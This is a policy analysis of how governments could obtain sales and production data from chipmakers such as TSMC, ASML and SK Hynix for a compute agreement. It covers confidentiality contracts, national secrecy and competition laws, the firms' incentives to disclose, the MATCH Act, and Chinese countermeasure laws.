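In January 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* summarised more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer. Buyers' demand for the chips they highlighted was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019, and their median stock of the scarcest chips fell from 40 days' supply to less than five. Commerce could also name the types of chip in shortest supply, such as microcontrollers made with 40- to 250-nanometre processes.

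The answers were useful even without customers' names, but the findings on demand and inventories came from buyers. Commerce credited its chart of how busy chip plants were to a report by the Semiconductor Industry Association. It published nothing that identified a hoarder, although one of its aims was to find hoarders. The restricted files may have contained more. Commerce said it would follow up with companies that gave less information than their peers, but it did not invoke the Defense Production Act.

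Answers like these would be much less useful for a compute agreement. Commerce reported medians, which hardly change if a few of 150 companies don't respond. An agreement would need totals, and a total for AI accelerators would be nearly useless without TSMC's figures. The agreement would also need separate figures for each product, which Commerce allowed the Korean companies to combine.

### Why a legal order can free a company to speak

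Contracts between chipmakers and their customers are rarely public, but they usually bar each side from disclosing the other's information unless a law, court or regulator requires it. A chipmaker required to disclose information normally has to warn its customer if it legally can, disclose no more than necessary, and ask the authority to keep the information confidential.

A voluntary questionnaire does not trigger the exception, so Samsung's explanation was probably sound. If Samsung had named its customers anyway, they could have sued it for damages or taken their business elsewhere. If Raimondo had carried out her threat, the companies might have found it easier to answer. American lawyers call an order a "friendly subpoena" when a company welcomes or even requests it because it lets the company disclose information without breaking a promise.

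Whether the exception covers a foreign order depends on the contract's wording. If the contract allows disclosure required by "applicable law", TSMC and a customer could disagree about whether an American rule applies to a sale in Taiwan. TSMC would be safest disclosing under a Taiwanese order. A request from a treaty body would not normally count as a legal requirement until Taiwan had put the treaty into domestic law.

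A company can also disclose confidential information if its customer consents. BIS already takes a similar approach with authorized designers, which must agree to supply information that TSMC then passes to Washington. TSMC, which refused to name any customers in 2021, now names some of them every quarter. An agreement could likewise make consent a condition of buying accelerators. Only a few companies buy them in very large numbers, so governments could even ask each one for consent.

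The customer's name is often not much of a secret. Nvidia's annual reports name TSMC as one of its foundries and all three HBM makers as suppliers. Nvidia would care much more about keeping the quantities confidential.

The five toolmakers that identified their largest Chinese customers to the House committee are a partial counterexample. Their contracts may have been looser than TSMC's. They also faced a committee that could issue subpoenas and that kept most of the details private.

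### Secrecy laws in Europe, South Korea and Taiwan

Several laws would apply alongside the contracts, and they differ in how they treat a voluntary report:

| Law | Would it block a voluntary report? | Would it yield to a legal order? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Trade Secrets Directive | Only for other companies' secrets | Yes, if the order rests on EU or national law |
| South Korea's industrial technology law | Only for protected technology sent abroad | Yes, through government approval |
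| Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act | Only for other companies' secrets | Very probably, if the order rests on Taiwanese law |
| Taiwan's National Security Act | Only for other companies' core technology | Very probably, if the order rests on Taiwanese law |
| US export-control confidentiality | No, it restricts officials | It limits what Washington can pass on |
| Competition law | Only if the data could reach rivals | Partly |

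The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive protects information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. This covers customer lists and production figures as well as technical designs. However, a disclosure is lawful if EU or national law requires or allows it. If the Netherlands passed a law requiring ASML to report where its machines are, the directive would allow ASML to comply. An American demand alone would not qualify for this exception, because American law is neither EU law nor the national law of a member state. ASML could still tell Washington its own secrets, such as how many machines it has built, because the directive does not stop a company from revealing its own information. But it would have to be careful with anything that belongs to a customer, which could include the data that machines send back.

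The directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. An ASML engineer who reported an illegal shipment could rely on it, so whistleblowers in Europe would have some protection from the start of an agreement.

South Korea's industrial technology law applies mainly to know-how. A list of HBM buyers and the number of stacks each received would not normally count as technology, so SK Hynix could probably report it without approval. Detailed yields for each production step are riskier to disclose, because they could reveal how well a process works. Inspectors who wanted to verify a yield figure would ask for those records. The government could approve their transfer, and a treaty's implementing law could give that approval in advance.

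A 2019 amendment also restricted what public bodies can disclose about national core technology, after a long dispute over whether the public could see workplace safety reports from Samsung's plants. SK Hynix might therefore be more willing to give information to the South Korean government than to an unfamiliar organisation, but the government would need clear legal authority to pass on the protected parts.

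Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act covers information used in production, sales or operations, so a customer's orders can qualify as trade secrets. The criminal offences require intent to gain unlawfully or to harm the owner, so a TSMC manager who filed an honest report with a government would be unlikely to go to prison. TSMC could still have to compensate a customer whose secrets it disclosed without permission.

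The penalties are much heavier under Taiwan's National Security Act, which legislators strengthened in 2022. Anyone who steals trade secrets involving "national core key technology" for a foreign country, or discloses them without authority, can face five to twelve years in prison. The government's list of such technology includes chipmaking processes at 14 nanometres and below. The offence covers disclosure to any foreign country, including the United States. In August 2025 prosecutors used the law against three people accused of taking data on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. TSMC can decide what to do with its own process data, but an employee who gave that data to a foreign inspector without TSMC's approval would be at serious risk of prosecution.

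None of these laws gives SK Hynix or TSMC a good legal reason to refuse if its own government passes a reporting law, but they do discourage both companies from volunteering customers' data to foreign governments.

### What happens to the data after a government has it

Companies would worry as much about leaks from the recipient as about breaching their own confidentiality duties. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires BIS to keep licence applications and similar filings confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Another US law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority.

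These protections would make it harder for BIS to share TSMC's quarterly reports with an agreement's inspectors. Officials would need legal authority even to share a report confidentially with another government. If the United States joined a compute agreement, Congress would probably have to say who could see the reports.

National statistical offices also commonly require manufacturers, including chipmakers, to report their production every month or year. But statistical law generally prevents these offices from using an individual company's answers for enforcement, because companies might otherwise lie. An agreement that used the same forms to catch violations could damage the statistics without getting honest answers.

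When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later surveyed the American chip industry, it tried to reassure companies by promising in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that individual answers would not affect their chances of receiving subsidies. A monitoring system could make a similar promise about taxes or trade disputes, but it could hardly promise to ignore evidence of a hidden shipment.

### The EU's power to demand company data

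ASML's home government could build on a limited power the EU already has to question chip companies. Under the EU Chips Act of 2023, the European Commission can demand information about production capabilities, capacity and disruptions once the EU has formally declared a chip supply crisis. The Commission can fine a company up to €300,000 for withholding the information or giving a misleading answer, which is about what ASML made in sales every five minutes in 2025.

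Outside a crisis, the Commission relies heavily on what companies choose to share, according to Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem*. The crisis provisions also require an EU company to tell the Commission if a non-EU government has asked for information about its chip business, so that the Commission can request the same information. For example, if Washington demanded ASML's machine records during a shortage, the Commission could request them too.

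The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0*, proposed in June 2026, would replace the 2023 law. It would let the Commission request information after receiving an alert about supply, without waiting for a formal crisis. In *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne*, the French trade publication Alliancy called this a break with the first law.

But under the proposal, companies would not have to answer the Commission's individual requests if they joined a platform, supported by the Commission, for sharing aggregated information that is not commercially sensitive. A company with something to hide could join, contribute to the totals and never have to provide its own figures. Aggregated data might be enough for a regulator that wants early warning of shortages, but it would be a poor way for a treaty body to find a few thousand missing accelerators.

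Chip factories that want a special status under the proposal would have to join the platform and assure the Commission that no other country's laws impose public service obligations on them that could undermine their duties to the EU. This assurance seems aimed at foreign orders to put certain customers first, and it does not expressly cover foreign requests for data.

The proposal was still going through the EU's legislative process on 28 October, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) was last updated. Even if it passes unchanged, it would mostly apply to the wrong part of the supply chain. TSMC's planned plant in Dresden will make older types of chip, mainly for cars and industry, and TSMC's accelerator records are in Taiwan. The EU's best opportunity is ASML, but the EU wrote its information powers to deal with shortages and would need a new legal purpose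 to use them for arms control.

### Why rivals must not see the figures

Competition law allows companies to report output to a government, but they can be punished for sharing the same numbers with one another. Companies that know each other's output, inventories and prices can raise prices together without signing an agreement.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three companies that now make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), all took part in a cartel that fixed the price of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, between about 1999 and 2002. In 2005 SK Hynix, then called Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $185 million, and Samsung agreed to pay $300 million. Some of their managers went to prison. Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine memory makers a total of €331 million, but it did not fine Micron because Micron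 had reported the cartel.

South Korea tightened its competition law at the end of 2021, and the law now treats an agreement between rivals to exchange information such as prices and output as a possible form of cartel.

Even a published sales total could reveal too much when there are only three suppliers. Suppose, with invented figures, that SK Hynix sells 5 million HBM stacks in a quarter, Samsung 3 million and Micron 2 million. If a treaty body published the 10 million total, Micron could subtract its own sales and learn that the other two had sold 8 million between them. If it published the total for an accelerator that used only SK Hynix's and Samsung's memory, each could work out the other's sales for that accelerator exactly.

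Inspectors could leak the same information by accident. If TSMC's accelerator count and the memory makers' reports didn't match, an inspector might ask Micron why Nvidia seemed to have bought so few stacks from it. Micron would then learn something about its rivals' sales. It would be safer to let an independent auditor compare the figures and question each company only about its own records.

Companies that are legally required to report can usually defend themselves by showing that the law left them no choice. That defence would not cover the three memory makers if they held a side meeting and agreed on how to fill in the form, or on how much to produce under an output cap. Competition authorities would need to be involved if companies helped design the reports.

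### Pooled statistics, and the end of SICAS

Chip companies already share sensitive sales figures without showing them to rivals. They report the figures in confidence to World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which publishes only totals by product type and region. Schemes like this normally merge or leave out a category if it has too few contributors or one company dominates it. Governments rely on the totals. For example, the European Parliamentary Research Service took its figure for the world chip market in 2025, $796 billion, from WSTS.

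Such rules protect categories like AI chips, where one designer dominates accelerators, one foundry makes most of them, and three companies make the memory. A total broad enough to hide Nvidia's sales could also hide a diversion. The 21,000 missing accelerators in the earlier example were 5 percent of one order but would be about 1 percent of a pooled quarterly total of 2 million, well within the normal changes in stocks and yields. WSTS also counts sales of finished chips, so it does not record how many wafers TSMC started.

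Another industry scheme, Semiconductor Industry Capacity Supply Statistics (SICAS), published quarterly figures on how many wafers the world's chip plants could process and how many they started, broken down by generation of technology. An agreement's inspectors could use similar figures to judge whether a foundry's reported output was plausible.

SICAS relied on companies to provide data voluntarily. In 2011 Taiwanese companies including TSMC and UMC, the island's second-largest foundry, stopped taking part, and the survey ended after publishing its figures for the last quarter of that year. The companies gave little public explanation. TSMC may have had less to gain than the others because, as the largest foundry, it made up so much of the total that rivals could learn more about it than it could about them. Without TSMC, the survey could not usefully measure the world's foundry capacity.

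## Does reporting pay?

TSMC may have left the SICAS survey because it gave away more than it got back. A chipmaker asked for its sales records would have to make the same comparison, with much more at stake. It could lose Chinese orders, other customers' trust and some of its secrets if it reported. If it didn't, it could be fined, lose access to American technology, or be banned from making sales that are still legal.

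### A comparison of expected costs

An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so a 10 percent chance of losing €1 billion has an expected cost of €100 million. A company that cared only about money would report voluntarily if

r × C + T + S < f × F + d × B

The left side is the expected cost of reporting, and the right side is the expected cost of staying silent.

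| Term | Meaning | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| C | Profit the company would lose if China punished it for reporting | Roughly, from published accounts |
| r | How much reporting raises the chance of that punishment | No |
| T | Profit lost because other customers trust the company less | No |
| S | Expected damage from leaked trade secrets | No |
| F | The penalty for silence: a fine or, at worst, the loss of American technology | The fine has a legal maximum, but nobody can put a price on the technology |
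| f | The chance that a regulator discovers and punishes the silence | No |
| B | Profit lost to a wider ban | Roughly, and estimates differ |
| d | How much reporting lowers the chance of that ban | No |

Nobody can measure any of the probabilities, so the formula cannot be used to decide whether a company should report, but it can show how optimistic a company would have to be for reporting to make sense. The term d is the difference that reporting makes to the chance of a ban, not the chance itself. If Congress would ban ASML's sales whether or not ASML reported, d is zero, and the threat of a ban gives ASML no reason to report.

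A company that has broken no rule and has no duty to report can't be fined for keeping quiet, so f × F drops out. It then has to weigh the risk of losing the Chinese market, customers and secrets against the hope of avoiding a ban.

### What ASML has at stake

ASML sold €32.7 billion of machines and services in 2025. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts China's share at 33 percent, or about €10.8 billion. It also reports an estimate by ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. On 2025 sales, the lost revenue would be about €4.7 billion a year, more than half of ASML's worldwide revenue from servicing and upgrades. His estimate therefore probably also includes lost sales of new machines, which Chinese plants wouldn't buy if nobody could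 repair them.

ASML doesn't publish its profit by country, but Dassen's two percentages are close enough to use sales for a rough comparison. If we leave out trust and secrets, reporting pays only when d is at least about 2.3 times r (10.8 ÷ 4.7). If ASML thought that giving customer data to Washington carried a 10 percent risk of losing all its Chinese business, it would expect reporting to pay only if it also believed that the data made a servicing ban at least 23 percentage points less likely.

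The figures for 2026 are more favourable to reporting. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue, or around €9 billion. If Dassen's percentages apply to 2026, the ratio falls to 20 ÷ 14.5, or about 1.4. China would also be unlikely to cut ASML off completely, since its chipmakers can't yet replace the machines. If China cancelled a quarter of its orders, ASML would need to lower the chance of a ban by only about a third of a point for each point of added risk.

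The drop from 33 to 20 percent exaggerates ASML's loss of Chinese business. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, gives China's 2025 share as 29.1 percent of all sales, which would be €9.5 billion. The 33 percent figure probably covers only machine sales, which ASML's quarterly results break down by region. By Zhang's figure, sales to China would fall by only about half a billion euros in 2026, and most of the change in share would come from growth elsewhere.

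Estimates of what a wider ban would cost also vary. JPMorgan expects the proposed controls to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). In October IO+ estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk, which is most of ASML's Chinese business. DutchNews noted in June that ASML has said in the past that export curbs would not materially hurt its results, because demand elsewhere would make up for them. If that is still true, both C and B are smaller than they look, because ASML would lose less if China punished it and gain less by heading off a ban.

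### Why TSMC and SK Hynix face different sums

In its 2025 quarterly results, TSMC attributed about three-quarters of its revenue to customers with headquarters in North America and only 7 to 9 percent to customers in China. Its Chinese revenue is around $10 billion a year, similar to ASML's, but its total revenue is more than $120 billion. TSMC's two largest customers, almost certainly Nvidia and Apple, together provide about a third of that total. TSMC also depends on American equipment and the engineers who maintain it, so losing American technology would threaten its whole business. TSMC would clearly lose more money by defying a legal order from Washington than by annoying Beijing.

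But money does not fully explain why TSMC refused to give Washington its customers' names in 2021, since China's share of its revenue was already only about a tenth. TSMC was probably more worried about breaking its promises to American customers (T) than about losing Chinese ones (r × C).

SK Hynix earned roughly two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from American customers, with China a distant second. Perhaps a quarter of its total revenue came from Nvidia, which could seriously damage SK Hynix by moving its orders to Samsung or Micron. A leak about HBM sales would almost certainly involve Nvidia.

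For now, Nvidia cannot easily change suppliers. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes a memory shortage driven overwhelmingly by AI, in which prices rose about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Data centres were expected to take 70 percent of all memory chips that year, and the largest cloud companies have signed long-term contracts to secure supplies. A memory maker that lost a Chinese buyer could probably sell the same output elsewhere, and one that upset an American buyer would probably keep the order. TSMC has similar protection because its most advanced production is also scarce. Memory makers and TSMC would therefore lose unusually little business by reporting during the shortage. But the shortage will not last forever, and a customer that resents a disclosure in 2027 could still switch suppliers in 2032.

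SK Hynix is also vulnerable because its factories in China need yearly American licences to import equipment. AI demand doesn't remove this weakness, since it helps the company find other buyers for its memory but doesn't let it move the factories.

A wider ban could even help SK Hynix. If Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC could no longer get their ASML machines repaired, their expansion might stall, and VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* suggests that Samsung and SK Hynix could benefit for a long time. So threatening to ban sales of chipmaking equipment to China would give ASML a reason to share information, but it would give SK Hynix almost none.

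### What a company gains by confessing

A voluntary self-disclosure is a company's own report to a regulator of a possible breach, made in the hope of a lower penalty. BIS sets out the credit in its penalty guidelines, which it revised in September 2024. The starting point for a fine depends on whether the company came forward and whether BIS considers the case egregious, meaning especially serious:

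| | Company disclosed the breach | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to half the value of the transaction | Up to the full value |
| Egregious case | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

For large sales, the maximum legal penalty is twice the value of the transaction. BIS then adjusts the penalty for factors such as cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance programme. Exyte, which confessed, paid about half the value of its deliveries, while Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments.

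Disclosure halves the fine but makes paying one much more likely. A company concerned only with the fine would stay silent about an ordinary breach unless it thought the chance of being caught was above 50 percent. BIS has tried to encourage disclosure by treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant breach as an aggravating factor. If that turns an ordinary case into an egregious one, the company risks a fine of twice the value of the sale by staying silent, compared with half the value if it discloses. Disclosure then lowers the expected fine once the chance of being caught passes 25 percent. The risk of prosecution lowers that threshold further, because the Justice Department has a policy of generally not prosecuting companies that promptly disclose export violations, cooperate and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances.

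A company can get the credit only if it reports the breach before the US government learns of it from someone else. TSMC told the Commerce Department about the Huawei dies after a Canadian laboratory had found them. The company might still qualify if no US agency already knew about them.

BIS also offers something closer to a reward for monitoring other companies. Since 2023 it has said that a company whose tip about another's breach leads to enforcement can receive credit if it later faces enforcement itself, even over something unrelated. If an ASML engineer noticed forbidden equipment in a Chinese plant, ASML could earn this credit by reporting it. But the credit is worth little to a company that never expects to need it, and BIS offers nothing comparable for reporting routine figures on lawful sales, which are most of what a compute agreement would require.

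### The MATCH Act, as of early December 2026

The largest threat to ASML is a change in the law. The company earns about a third of its sales as operating income, so Dassen's estimate implies a loss of roughly €1.8 billion a year, several times the $252 million that Applied Materials paid.

The bipartisan MATCH Act would push American allies to copy US restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. Zhang explains that the Senate version would give the US government 150 days after enactment, extendable by up to 90, to determine whether negotiations with allies had succeeded. If they had failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose its own restrictions on the foreign equipment. The House version allows 240 days and passed the Foreign Affairs Committee 36 to 8, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the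 opinion newsletter Amuse on X, which opposes the bill.

The restrictions would cover new immersion DUV machines, including models that ASML can still sell to China, and the servicing of machines already in certain Chinese plants. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament in June that companies would need a licence for servicing and that, under the draft, the United States would normally refuse it.

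Congress has since softened the rule on servicing. Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the latest text still requires American permission for servicing but no longer bans it outright. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve attaching the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. As of 5 December, though, Congress had not voted on the combined bill, and Donald Trump would still have to sign it.

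The Netherlands has lobbied hard against the act. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on preventing its passage. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. After a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on one another, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). France's trade minister said the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. A senior European official told reporters that the White House had told the Europeans the initiative belongs to Congress. Sjoerdsma said the administration could still choose to stop it.

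The Dutch government objects to American law applying to Dutch exports, but it has been much more relaxed about sharing information. When the House committee asked ASML for details of its Chinese sales in 2024, then trade minister Klever (2024) told parliament that it was up to ASML whether to answer. In July 2026, Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that the Netherlands regularly exchanges information on export controls with the United States and other partners, but he declined to say whether that included anything about ASML. ASML therefore has to consider that the US government might eventually see what it files with the Dutch government.

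### Did ASML offer to be Washington's "eyes and ears"?

In November 2025, two journalists who had covered ASML for Bloomberg claimed that the company had offered information to escape a servicing ban. The claim concerns 2023, when the Dutch government had agreed with Washington to restrict ASML's more advanced DUV machines. The restrictions were to start that September and apply fully from January 2024.

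For the months in between, the two governments had an informal understanding that ASML would limit its deliveries to China, as Bloomberg first reported in January 2024 (republished in The Japan Times, 2024). According to the story, this was meant to give buyers outside China priority for immersion DUV machines, but demand elsewhere was weak, ASML turned to Chinese buyers, and the Dutch government allowed more shipments. The United States responded with its own limits on DUV exports in October 2023, and later that year American officials asked ASML to halt some scheduled deliveries, according to AJOT's copy of the same story. On 1 January 2024 ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) confirmed that the Dutch government had partly withdrawn a licence for two models, affecting a small number of Chinese customers.

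Baazil and Koc's book *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world", 2025) goes further, according to *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, 3DTested's copy of a Tom's Hardware article. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, allegedly sold more machines than the understanding allowed. Mark Rutte, then prime minister, warned him that ASML "was venturing into dangerous territory" and said his government felt misled and humiliated. When Washington wanted to stop ASML from servicing machines in China, Wennink allegedly proposed that its engineers keep servicing them and report on what they saw in Chinese plants.

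The book attributes the remark that ASML could be Washington's "eyes and ears in China" to an unnamed senior American official, not to Wennink.

Baazil and Koc write that they spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved, mostly on condition of anonymity. They say important revelations always rest on several sources and never on one side alone. ASML did not cooperate, but the two spoke independently to people inside the company. Readers cannot check which sources supported the claim about the offer, or whether any of them heard it from Wennink himself.

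ASML denied the claim on the day the press reported it, calling any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading" (*Statement relating to recent book publication*, 2025). The company had told the authors before publication that statements in the book were highly inaccurate. It also denied that it "would or did consciously and willingly" break an agreement with any government. This denial is narrower than the first, since ASML could have exceeded the agreed deliveries without believing it was breaking an agreement.

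The sharpest published doubts come from Sanne van der Lugt, a China expert at the Leiden Asia Center. In *ASML deserved better* (2025), an opinion article mostly about a Dutch television report on ASML's spare parts, she called the story of the broken understanding thinly sourced. She also wrote that Koc had told her privately, with another China expert present, that the US government had deliberately leaked him the information behind some of his ASML stories. Readers can't check that conversation either. A leak can be accurate, but American officials were pressing for tighter controls, which gave them a reason to make ASML look untrustworthy. Van der Lugt argued that governments, not companies, are responsible for export policy. That argument has some force here, because the understanding was between governments and the Dutch government reportedly allowed the extra shipments.

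The understanding and the surge in shipments are fairly well supported, though Bloomberg's story and the book are not independent of each other. The offer remains unproven. Most of the news coverage came from a single Dutch newspaper article about the book, so the number of outlets that repeated the claim is not additional evidence. Making such an offer would fit ASML's incentives, because a servicing ban would be expensive by Dassen's estimate and secret reports would have done the company little harm unless they became public.

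The allegation became public, and ASML still expected about €9 billion of sales in China the following year. Its Chinese customers may not have believed it, or they may have had no better supplier.

### Offering information under threat

Nvidia's case is better documented. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be technically impossible. On 30 November, when the act was close to succeeding, Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can show where processors are during a US government audit. Lawmakers still approved the act for the defence bill. The announcement may yet help Nvidia if the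 Commerce Department accepts the software as a way to comply.

The five toolmakers that answered the House committee did worse. The committee used their sales data to show that five restricted Chinese companies were among each toolmaker's 30 largest customers (Taipei Times, 2025). It then called for broader, coordinated bans on exports of chipmaking tools (TrendForce). Shares in Applied Materials and ASML fell after the committee's report came out, according to *ASML, KLA fall after US House panel calls out industry for sales* (2025), a news story reposted by Awesome Capital. In November 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and two other chairmen urged Congress to pass the MATCH Act.

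Moolenaar might well have supported a ban without the data. But a company deciding whether to answer the next request would reasonably worry that d is negative, meaning its figures would make a ban more likely. A government that wants voluntary reports would have to promise not to use them to justify new restrictions on lawful sales, and a congressional committee cannot make that promise for Congress.

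The softened MATCH Act could put a version of the alleged 2023 bargain into law. BIS can attach conditions to licences, so it could let ASML service a Chinese plant provided ASML reports how many machines are there and whether they are running. Washington would have a reason to do this, because a complete ban would end visits by ASML's engineers. *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times, quotes a lithography veteran who expects the machines would then pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company that could also hire ASML's local staff. But Chinese plants would know about a published licence condition and might refuse to let the engineers in.

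### Why a rule for every rival is easier to accept

If SK Hynix alone reported its customers, a buyer that valued secrecy could move some orders to Samsung or Micron. If all three had to report, the buyer would gain nothing by switching, and T would fall close to zero. China would also find it harder to punish several suppliers at once, since that would cut it off from most of the market.

A common duty also solves the free-rider problem. If ASML's disclosures persuaded Congress to drop a ban, Tokyo Electron and Nikon would benefit too, without disclosing anything. Each company would therefore prefer to let a rival go first, and under a voluntary scheme they might all wait. S is the only cost that a common duty could raise, because an office holding every company's figures would be a more attractive target for spies than any single company.

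American toolmakers already resent rules that bind them more tightly than their competitors. MeriTalk reported that the House committee found US controls had created an "unlevel playing field" because foreign toolmakers could sell billions of dollars of equipment a year to restricted Chinese companies. The MATCH Act's sponsors present it partly as a remedy. A shared reporting duty would appeal to American toolmakers because it would also bind their competitors, and it would cost ASML much less than a shared ban.

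A rule that covers only American, Dutch, Japanese and Korean companies would still leave out Chinese ones. One of them, Aishengna, plans to make five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of China's market for chipmaking tools has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. Van der Lugt told Reuters that Chinese firms already doubt they can rely on Dutch technology in the long run, so ASML has already lost some of the trust it might lose by reporting. Unless an agreement also bound Aishengna, a Chinese plant that objected to ASML's reports could buy Aishengna's machines instead, though for now they would be worse.

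## How could China punish a company that reports?

A Chinese chip plant that objected to ASML's reports could at most buy its machines elsewhere, but the Chinese government can ban a foreign company from trading with China, freeze its property there, refuse visas to its managers, or stop Chinese suppliers from selling to it. As far as is publicly known, the government has never punished a chipmaker for giving customer data to another government. But in 2025 it blacklisted a laboratory whose findings had helped foreign governments, and in 2026 it twice ordered people not to help European investigators who wanted information from China.

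### What triggers each law

China has written most of the relevant laws since 2020. They overlap, and their vague wording gives officials a lot of freedom.

| Law | What triggers it | What China can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | A foreign organisation harms China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or cuts off a Chinese company against normal market practice | Ban trade and investment, fine the company, refuse entry to its staff |
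| Rules on foreign laws with reach into China (2021) | A foreign law stops Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country | Order people not to comply, and let those harmed by compliance sue |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Someone helps to make or carry out a foreign state's discriminatory measures against China | Freeze assets, ban dealings, refuse visas |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Someone in China gives data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without approval | Fine a company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and suspend its business |
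| Decree 834, on supply chains (2026) | A foreign organisation disrupts supplies to Chinese companies or discriminates against them, or someone collects supply-chain information in China illegally | Ban trade and investment, refuse visas |
| Decree 835, on foreign jurisdiction (2026) | Someone promotes or helps to carry out a foreign measure that China has ruled improper | Blacklist, fine or prosecute, and freeze assets |

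The Data Security Law protects only data stored in China, so it would not stop ASML from giving records kept at its headquarters to the Dutch government. It would probably cover production records at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, so the plant would need Chinese approval before giving them to a foreign enforcement agency. It is less clear whether the law covers copies that the parent company already holds in South Korea.

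The Unreliable Entity List is a greater danger to a company that reports from its home country, because officials need only decide that the report harmed China's "development interests". The commerce ministry added 67 names to the list in 2025, up from three in 2024, according to Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026). China also uses the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law regularly. In December 2025 it responded to American arms sales to Taiwan by freezing the Chinese assets of 20 American military-related companies and banning dealings with them, according to Xinhua's *China imposes countermeasures against U.S. defense-related companies, senior executives*.

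Under Decree 835, the justice ministry can rule that a foreign measure is improper, after which nobody may help carry it out. Foreign organisations that take part in the measure can be put on a new Malicious Entity List, and the penalties can extend to companies they actually control. Chinese companies harmed by the measure can sue those who enforced it, with guidance and support from the authorities, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). It is unclear how far Chinese courts could reach a defendant with no assets in China, but ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix all have assets there.

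If the ministry ruled against an American reporting rule, a company subject to both countries' laws could end up breaking one of them. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) suggests that such a company could ask the Chinese authorities for permission to comply with the foreign measure.

Decree 834 would matter most if a report led a company to stop selling. Before the decree, China took countermeasures mainly in response to foreign sanctions. The decree broadens the grounds for them, which the German law firm GvW considers its main change (GvW's *State Council Order No. 834* (2026)). Under procedures issued in June, the commerce ministry can open a case itself or at a company's request, so a Chinese plant that lost its maintenance contract could ask for an investigation. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons note that the ministry has no fixed deadline and can rule in the foreign company's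 absence (Huxiu's *商务部发布产业链供应链安全调查办法 建立出口管制双向规制机制* (2026)). The ministry can also block exports of ordinary goods to that company, even if they are not on a control list.

The same decree restricts collecting supply-chain information inside China. Lawyers quoted by Mondaq see it mainly either as a reminder of existing data and espionage laws, in which case legitimate audits would stay legal, or as a measure against gathering information for foreign sanctions. On either reading, an ASML engineer could record a machine's condition to repair it, but would be at much greater risk if ASML sent the same notes to Washington.

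In late November 2026, three American agencies warned companies about these two decrees and four others. One of the four creates ways to challenge protection for chip designs and to license the designs without the owner's consent, according to Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026). The American government has a political interest in stressing these risks, but its description of the two main decrees broadly matches the law firms'.

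### Why did China blacklist TechInsights?

On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry put 14 foreign organisations on its Unreliable Entity List, including TechInsights, the Canadian laboratory that had found TSMC's dies in Huawei's processor. They can no longer trade with China or invest there, and nobody in China may do business with them, including by sending them data or sensitive information, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025).

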